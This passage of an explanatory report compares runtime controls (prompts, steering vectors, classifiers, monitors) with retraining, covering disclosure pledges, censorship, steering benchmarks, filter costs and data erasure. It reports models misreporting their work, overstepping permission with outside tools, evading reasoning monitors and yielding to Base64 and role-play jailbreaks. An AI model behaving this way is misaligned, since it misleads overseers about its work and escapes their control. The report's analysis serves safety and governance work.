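A two-person rule would address the first problem. The software would reject any manifest without a second person's signature, so nobody could put a new prompt into use alone. Suppose 50 employees can change a prompt, and each has a 1% chance per year of making a harmful change without permission. The chance of at least one such change in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. If a second person has to approve each change and wrongly accepts one harmful change in ten, the chance falls to 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. This assumes that the reviewer reads the change and does not approve it as a favour to a friend.

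xAI already had a review process in May 2025, so a written rule isn't enough. Employees must have no other way to alter the live prompt, including through program code that inserts old instructions. Emergencies need an exception, or the rule will slow down rollbacks. One person could have permission to restore a version that two people approved earlier, provided it isn't on the list of versions too dangerous to restore, but not to write new text. None of this would stop an owner or chief executive who can order two employees to sign.

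Forethought's proposals target companies that deliberately hide changes. A company would pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that degrade or alter answers under particular conditions, such as when a classifier recognises a certain subject or group of users. An employee who found one could then reasonably report it as a breach, just as they could report a violation of the company's published rules for its model. Forethought also wants companies to disclose conditional interventions prominently rather than in an obscure part of a long document. This requirement is essential because Anthropic had disclosed the Fable 5 safeguard and could have argued that it kept the pledge. The pledge wouldn't have covered Grok's prompt change in May, which applied to every user of the bot.

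A "system spec" would cover more. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish model specs, which describe how they intend their models to behave. Forethought suggests either applying the same standard to every deployed system or writing a separate specification for the whole system, including its prompts, filters and steering vectors. If Anthropic had treated Claude's constitution this way, staff could have objected before launch that the hidden safeguard broke the company's own rules. But the AI Safety Index found no detailed model specification for seven of the nine companies it examined, including xAI, so most would have to write one first.

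Forethought admits that such pledges offer rather weak protection. Companies can also withdraw them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the largest developers have weakened important safety commitments. The AI Safety Index cites as an example the promises by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to pause development near certain danger levels.

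Public changelogs would give outsiders a record to check. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* argued for open system prompts after the Grok incident. Some jurisdictions have begun to require or encourage disclosure in particular contexts, according to *Prompt Governance?* (2026). *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) notes that voluntary disclosure sometimes follows public pressure, and that researchers know little about what users want to learn from it. A log of prompts alone would have missed the steering vectors and adapters in Fable 5, so a useful changelog has to list every kind of intervention and the conditions that trigger it.

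Outside verification would show whether the log is accurate. Camargo proved that answers alone can't reveal whether an intervention caused them, so an auditor needs access to the system or an attestation that covers all its parts. Auditors should also send identical requests from accounts that appear to belong to different people, because an intervention aimed at one political party would not affect an ordinary test account. Forethought expects third-party verification to eventually replace voluntary pledges.

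### Censorship and the comparison with retraining

Forethought also warns that if a company can alter answers invisibly, governments could pressure it to do so. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, extend this concern to alignment research as a whole. The methods that make a model refuse to explain how to build a bomb can also make it refuse to discuss a massacre. They count such use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision.

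They compare three stages at which a censor could intervene:

| | Filtering the original training data | Further training | Control when the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The training pipeline | The weights | The running system |
| Computing power | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
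| Depth of change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

China provides examples of all three. Companies there use keyword lists to filter politically sensitive material out of training data. The internet regulator reportedly requires them to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether answers are "safe", and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. About half of these prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists also saw the model Yi-large write an answer critical of President Xi and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had reacted to the finished text.

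Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, but they call for independent audits, competition between models, better public understanding and standard tests for political bias and suppressed information. Such tests could work without the provider's cooperation, but a fixed set of questions would miss an intervention aimed at a small group. They also discuss the view that jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, protect freedom just as private networks help people get around internet censorship. On that view, a filter as hard to break as Anthropic's would be harmful if a censor controlled it.

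Allowing changes only through retraining would make misuse by one employee harder, since that person would need access to the weights and considerable computing power. It would also make it harder to target individuals. Everyone who uses a retrained model gets the same weights, so the model can treat one group differently only if the software identifies the user or the conversation gives clues.

Retraining offers much less protection against companies or governments that want to censor, because these organisations have the staff and computers to retrain a model, and the result lasts longer. Some Western models avoid sensitive subjects when users write in simplified Chinese, apparently because censorship had already shaped the Chinese text they were trained on. Their developers may not have intended this, and they can't correct it by deleting an instruction. After Grok's antisemitic posts,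 Musk reported spending several hours trying to correct its politics through the system prompt. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* quotes his conclusion that the problem was in the foundation model, and his hope that the next one would be better. An owner who can't get the desired opinions through a prompt can try changing the training data instead.

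Retraining leaves more of a public record in the EU than prompt changes do. The training-data summary for Grok 4.6 identifies it as a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5, while the public prompt repository had no entry for that year. But such summaries describe training data in broad categories and size ranges, so they wouldn't reveal that a developer had rewarded answers favourable to one party.

DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so another company can run them with its own system prompt and without the filters on DeepSeek's own service. Any political refusals that DeepSeek trained into the weights remain in the downloaded model, and removing them requires changing the weights.

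## Where removable controls fall short of retraining

The persistence of trained refusals is a drawback to critics of censorship but an advantage in a safeguard against weapons. Even while in place, removable controls such as steering vectors and filters often work only partly or have considerable downsides.

### How reliable is steering?

A developer who deploys a steering vector usually sets its strength once. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, tested steering under that condition. They chose the strength for each method on a separate set of questions, fixed it, and measured the probability that the model gave to the answer showing the desired behaviour. The multiple-choice questions covered eight behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and hallucination. Each method faced three tests:

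- control: on ordinary questions, the desired answer has to be probable enough, clearly more probable than without steering, and consistently so;
- capability: scores on general knowledge and reading tests must not fall much;
- robustness: the effect has to survive when the same questions come with a role-playing preamble, in a different template or in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits.

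The researchers reported refusal results for two methods on four models, and none of the eight method-model pairs passed the control test. Inference-Time Intervention also failed the capability test on every model, while Contrastive Activation Addition passed it on all four. The table shows the average probability of the refusing answer under Contrastive Activation Addition.

| Model | No steering | Steered | Steered, Base64 | Share retained |
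|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 66% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 76% |
| Gemma-7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 83% |

The Base64 results are weaker evidence than they look, because all four are close to 0.5, the figure that guessing between two options would give. These small models may have been unable to read the questions. Gemma-7B was the only model to pass the robustness test, but steering had raised its figure only to 0.58, so the figure had less room to fall.

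The role-playing preamble is a fairer test, and its effects were mixed. On refusal, it changed the steered probability by between −0.05 and +0.13. On hallucination, it removed more than half of Llama-2-7B-Chat's gain from steering, 0.11 under one method and 0.15 under the other.

The models date from 2023 and 2024, and choosing an option is easier to measure than writing an answer, so the benchmark results don't establish how well steering works on today's largest models. They are still a reason for developers to test a vector at the strength they intend to ship, with the prompts and formats their users send.

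### Side effects of steering

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured the side effects of steering each of 67 behaviours in three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. For each steered behaviour, they ran 96 prompts four times at each of five strengths, producing about 128,000 answers per model. Another language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. The researchers used the slope of a behaviour's score against steering strength to measure the size and direction of each side effect.

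Steering one behaviour significantly changed another in 33% to 50% of the pairs tested, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median side effect moved the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of steering strengths, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. Some vectors had far fewer side effects than others. On the smallest model, steering initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected nine. Depending on the model, 15 to 20 of the 67 vectors did not reliably change even their target behaviour.

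Side effects between two traits can also have opposite signs. On the same small model, steering towards thoroughness made answers more open about uncertainty, but steering towards openness about uncertainty made them less thorough. Such reversals occurred in 18% to 26% of the pairs where both effects were significant. They undermine the common shortcut of assuming that vectors with dissimilar directions won't interfere. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is the same in either order, so it can't predict effects with opposite signs. Such measures explained at most 23% of the variation. A low cosine with the model's refusal direction was no evidence that a vector would leave refusals unchanged.

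Ong and colleagues therefore built a forecast that treats the two behaviours differently:

forecast effect of i on j = ⟨Wvᵢ, rⱼ⟩

vᵢ is the steering vector for behaviour i. The matrix W estimates how a shift at the steered layer appears four or five layers later, and rⱼ is a probe that detects behaviour j there. The angle brackets denote the dot product, which is positive if the shift points towards behaviour j and negative if it points away. The researchers fitted W and the probes to at most about 2,000 ordinary answers per model, without any steering.

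For the tenth of side effects it ranked as strongest, the forecast got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The forecast was worse at predicting size. A developer can better identify the largest effects from each behaviour's average response to other vectors, but has to steer the model many times to measure those averages.

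The forecast gets the direction wrong in about a quarter of the flagged cases, so it can't replace an admission gate, but a developer can use it to decide which of the 67 behaviours to test first. The forecast is based on a language model's scores. A second model's scores largely matched them, but people who rated answers blind reproduced the first model's ordering on only four of 15 headline behaviours.

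Retraining has side effects as well. Ostermann and colleagues write that full fine-tuning is prone to unintended drift and to forgetting earlier abilities, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback often changes behaviour globally. Ong and colleagues did not repeat their measurements on fine-tuned models, so their figures don't show which method has more side effects.

### What filters cost

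Safeguard classifiers have better evidence behind them than steering vectors, and their overhead has fallen quickly. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic trained input and output filters on synthetic examples written from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. In an automated test, the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the compute needed to answer by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, that would mean 38,000 extra refusals, and presumably nearly all of them would be mistakes.

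The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), screens in two stages. A cheap classifier looks at everything and passes suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. If the two stages cost c₁ and c₂ per exchange and a share p goes on to the second, the average cost is

c = c₁ + p × c₂

Suppose the first stage needs 0.2% of the main model's computation, the second needs 25%, and 3% of exchanges reach the second stage. The second stage then adds an average of 0.75%, for a total of about 1%. In Anthropic's tests, the full design used a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier that read every exchange. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, or 5,000 conversations a day on the same service.

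Part of the saving comes from probes that read the main model's own activations. These probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations, but the developer has to recheck the probes after every retraining.

Monitoring agents costs more than screening chats. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, OpenAI has accepted a 20% compute overhead for its new safety monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes monitoring everything an agent does in a task, including its written reasoning. An operator pays for monitoring on every request but for training only once. If a service spends $1 million a day on computation, a 20% monitor would cost $200,000 a day and match the cost of a $10 million training run in 50 days. A 1% filter would take 1,000 days. The comparison is only a guide, because a developer who trains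 the model to behave better will usually keep some monitoring anyway.

A monitor can also become less effective when the model changes, even if the monitor stays the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning.

Filters can take a long time to build. An operator can switch on a finished classifier in minutes, but someone first has to collect examples, train it, test it against attacks and reduce its false alarms. When that work takes longer than training the model, it delays the release. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

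### How well training generalises

A filter catches what its developer designed it to detect. Retraining could do better if what the model learned also applied to situations nobody had listed, but the evidence on whether this happens is mixed.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, even though they had only given advice in the training examples. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well also helped. Training on cases like those in the test raised the test scores but did not improve the results of separate audits.

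That last result is a warning for anyone who retrains a model to repair a particular fault. The obvious approach is to collect the failures, train on corrected versions, and check whether similar failures have stopped. A model can pass that check and still behave no better elsewhere. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because training on reasons and advice carried over in one set of experiments, while much of the training developers do apparently doesn't.

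OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that new training techniques raised the share of requests the model refused in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests to 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This training also leaves fewer attacks for filters to catch. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the requests that the model fails to refuse. Then 4.1% of the attacks get through with the older model (41% × 0.1) and 0.85% with the newer one (8.5% × 0.1). The real gain may be smaller, since a trick that gets past the model may also get past the classifier.

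Resistance to jailbreaks is only one part of good behaviour. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on LessWrong, compares flagged misbehaviour by Astra and Sol in simulated coding work. The most serious category it discusses, actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, was about half as common in Astra, while the two milder categories were almost equally common in both models. The critique concludes that OpenAI trained away the worst symptoms and left the underlying fault. Another explanation is that some serious misbehaviour became milder, which would keep the milder categories about as common even as the model improved. But the critique cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Astra, despite its gain on jailbreaks, still took malicious actions in simulated environments up to 12% of the time when it was unclear whether internet access was allowed.

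### GPT-6.1 Astra: a fault too broad to patch?

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called this a delay. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*, followed the Wall Street Journal in calling it a cancellation. The model was less lazy than its predecessor, but it was also less honest about what it had or hadn't done and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

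OpenAI could have tried to contain both faults with inference-time controls. Software can use the log of tool calls to check a claim that the model ran a test. It can also hold every payment or deletion by an agent until the user approves. Such checks work well for actions that a rule can name, but less well when permission depends on the conversation. For example, a user who asks an agent to "get this program running" may or may not want it to install other software.

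The arithmetic is unfavourable when a fault can appear at any step. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps per task and oversteps its permission at 0.2% of them. The chance of at least one such action in a task is

1 − 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 9.5%

A monitor that catches 90% of violations reduces this to about 1%. But if the monitor also wrongly stops 1% of harmless steps, it interrupts 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, of 50-step tasks that contain no violation. Monitoring for a narrow fault, such as a tendency to delete one kind of file, causes fewer false alarms because the monitor can ignore unrelated steps.

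A prompt would also have trouble here, because the fault is tied to a behaviour OpenAI wanted. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described the problem as finding "the right line between staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness". An instruction to ask first would apply to every task, so the model would ask more often both when it should and when it shouldn't. To ask at the right moments, the model needs better judgement, which usually means more training.

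A patch is reasonable when software can recognise the fault, the fault occurs in few situations, and the developer can suppress it without losing something useful. GPT-6.1 Astra's overstepping fell well short of at least the last two conditions. The model's false reports were better suited to a patch that checks them against the logs, though a summary can mislead without contradicting a log.

Further training did not clearly solve the problem either. By November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found that both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI also found them less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted their threshold for refusing high-risk requests, which Mowshowitz considers a partial remedy. Some of the dishonesty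 that had helped to stop one release therefore seems to have persisted in the next, in a milder form.

### Controls that don't travel with a downloaded model

Ansari's ratings of 20 controls help show which ones still work when people download a model. The ratings cover four kinds of adversary: the developer, the deployer who runs the model, the user who sends requests, and the person who fine-tunes or builds on the model. Each kind is considered at low, medium and high capability, for a total of 12 cases.

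The controls did best against users. Ansari rated 13 of the 20 controls adequate against a user with few resources, six against one with moderate resources and three against one with the resources of a state. Output filters were adequate in only two of the 12 cases, against the weakest deployer and the weakest user. A more capable deployer runs the model without them.

Only hardware attestation, cryptographic signatures on tool calls, and rate limits offered even partial protection against a deployer with a state's resources. Signatures help because such a deployer can't forge them without the signing key. Rate limits help only if the deployer still needs a commercial platform to reach a large scale. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the controls for readiness and agreed exactly on five, but did not check their strength against adversaries.

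Ansari distinguishes three places where a developer can put a restriction, and they fare differently after a download:

| Location of the control | On the developer's service | In a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Main weights | Works as trained | Remains until someone trains or edits it away |
| Software that runs the model, such as tool permissions | Works if nobody bypasses it | Works only if the new operator installs it |
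| Provider's platform, such as account limits or suspension | Works | Absent |

Refusals trained into the weights last longest, but they can still be removed. Ansari cites work by Qi and colleagues showing that fine-tuning can disable a model's safeguards, and Glass and colleagues removed most refusals by editing the weights directly. Retraining therefore protects a downloaded model much better against people who use it unmodified than against people with the skill to alter it.

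Ansari gives filters low ratings against fine-tuners because he assumes that anyone who alters the weights can also get around the filter. But if someone fine-tunes a model through a provider's service and the provider still runs a separate classifier on every answer, that classifier can keep working. Ansari acknowledges that a reader who counts this would rate some controls higher. A model running on a private computer has no such provider. Ansari sees no shared way to monitor it and would govern the hardware instead.

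Correcting a downloaded model is also slow and incomplete. The developer can publish a safer version, but can't make anyone install it or delete the old one. A fault that a hosted service could patch in an hour may persist for years in downloaded copies, so a developer who plans to release weights has more reason to fix it through training before release.

### Blocking an answer is not erasing the data

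A filter can stop a model from repeating a fact about someone without removing the fact from the model. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask a company to correct inaccurate personal data and, in some circumstances, to erase it. In April 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date. It could block answers to prompts containing the person's name, but that would block everything else about them.

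A second complaint, in Norway in March 2025, concerned a much worse error. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons. The story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. ChatGPT later began searching the web to answer such questions and stopped repeating the story, but noyb argued that a company may not hide false information from users while continuing to process it internally. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model to stop it producing inaccurate results about him.

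Whether a filter satisfies the law depends partly on whether the weights contain personal data. In a 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models do not store such data, so people's rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs. On that view, blocking a false answer could be enough. The European Data Protection Board was more cautious in December 2024, saying that authorities must judge case by case whether someone could extract personal data from a model, and that they may order a company to erase unlawfully processed data or even the model.

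A filter that looks for a person's name misses a question about "the man from Trondheim with three sons", and a broader filter would block answers about other people. Anyone inside the company who runs the model without the filter can still get the original answer, and so can anyone who obtains the weights.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has required companies to delete models as well as data, and switching off the relevant feature would not have satisfied either of the orders described here. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete face recognition models and algorithms developed with its users' photos. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy data that an app had collected from children without their parents' consent, along with the algorithms derived from it.

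For a large language model, such an order could mean retraining from a point before the unlawful data went in. Fine-tuning the model not to mention a fact takes less compute, but it may only suppress the fact. In experiments by Glass and colleagues, suppressed refusals largely came back after ordinary fine-tuning, and a suppressed fact might too.

Separate storage makes deletion much easier. If a hospital keeps patients' records in a retrieval index, it can delete one patient's file without changing the model, because the file was never in the weights. If it trained an adapter on those records, it can delete the adapter and train a replacement without that patient's data, leaving the main weights alone. It also has to find every copy of the file or adapter, including any weights it merged the adapter into. Old versions that a developer archived for rollback are a liability here because they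 still contain the material it was ordered to delete. The developer can usually keep the manifest and its hashes as a record of what it deleted.

### A quick patch first, then a trained correction

Since interventions are quick and training can go deeper, developers often use both. OpenAI patched a prompt first to deal with GPT-4o's flattery and GPT-5.5's goblins. A careful version of this practice has five steps:

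1. Add the patch, and record in the manifest which fault it is for and which test detects that fault.
2. Collect failures from the logs, use some of them for training and keep the rest for testing.
3. Retrain the model, and test it on different kinds of cases too, since success on similar ones may not carry over.
4. Compare the new model with and without the patch.
5. Remove the patch in a staged release, but keep its test for every later model.

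OpenAI does part of the last step. According to its safety overview, it tests Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier periods, so an attack that once needed a patch becomes a test for later versions.

The fourth step can show that a patch is no longer worth keeping. Suppose the helpdesk assistant gave wrong answers about refunds, and the developer added a filter that blocks doubtful ones. The figures below are invented.

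| | Wrong answers about refunds | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, no filter | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Old model with filter | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| New model with filter | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| New model, no filter | 0.5% | 1.0% |

The filter was worth having on the old model. The new model words its answers differently, and in every thousand conversations the filter now prevents one wrong answer and blocks 30 harmless questions. Confirming such a small difference in wrong answers takes about 70,000 conversations per group, by the formula used earlier for A/B tests, while the difference in blocked questions shows up after a few hundred.

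After retraining, the developer should remove patches for particular faults but keep independent layers of protection against severe harm. A filter against requests for biological weapons should stay, for example, because a single failure could be disastrous and a trained refusal that works 91.5% of the time would let too many requests through.

Training can also build in a control for operators to adjust later. OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make its refusals stricter for users it has flagged as high-risk. The ability is in the weights, but the setting is in the deployment configuration, so OpenAI can change it for one account and log the change. Each setting still needs testing, and a retrained model may refuse different requests at the same setting.

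Correcting a model by retraining may be getting faster. *GPT-6 Astra*, a LessWrong commentary on the model's system card, says that OpenAI could train GPT-6.1 largely within a week. If so, training is no longer the slow part. OpenAI still had to find out how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved, and it did not release the model because of what it found.
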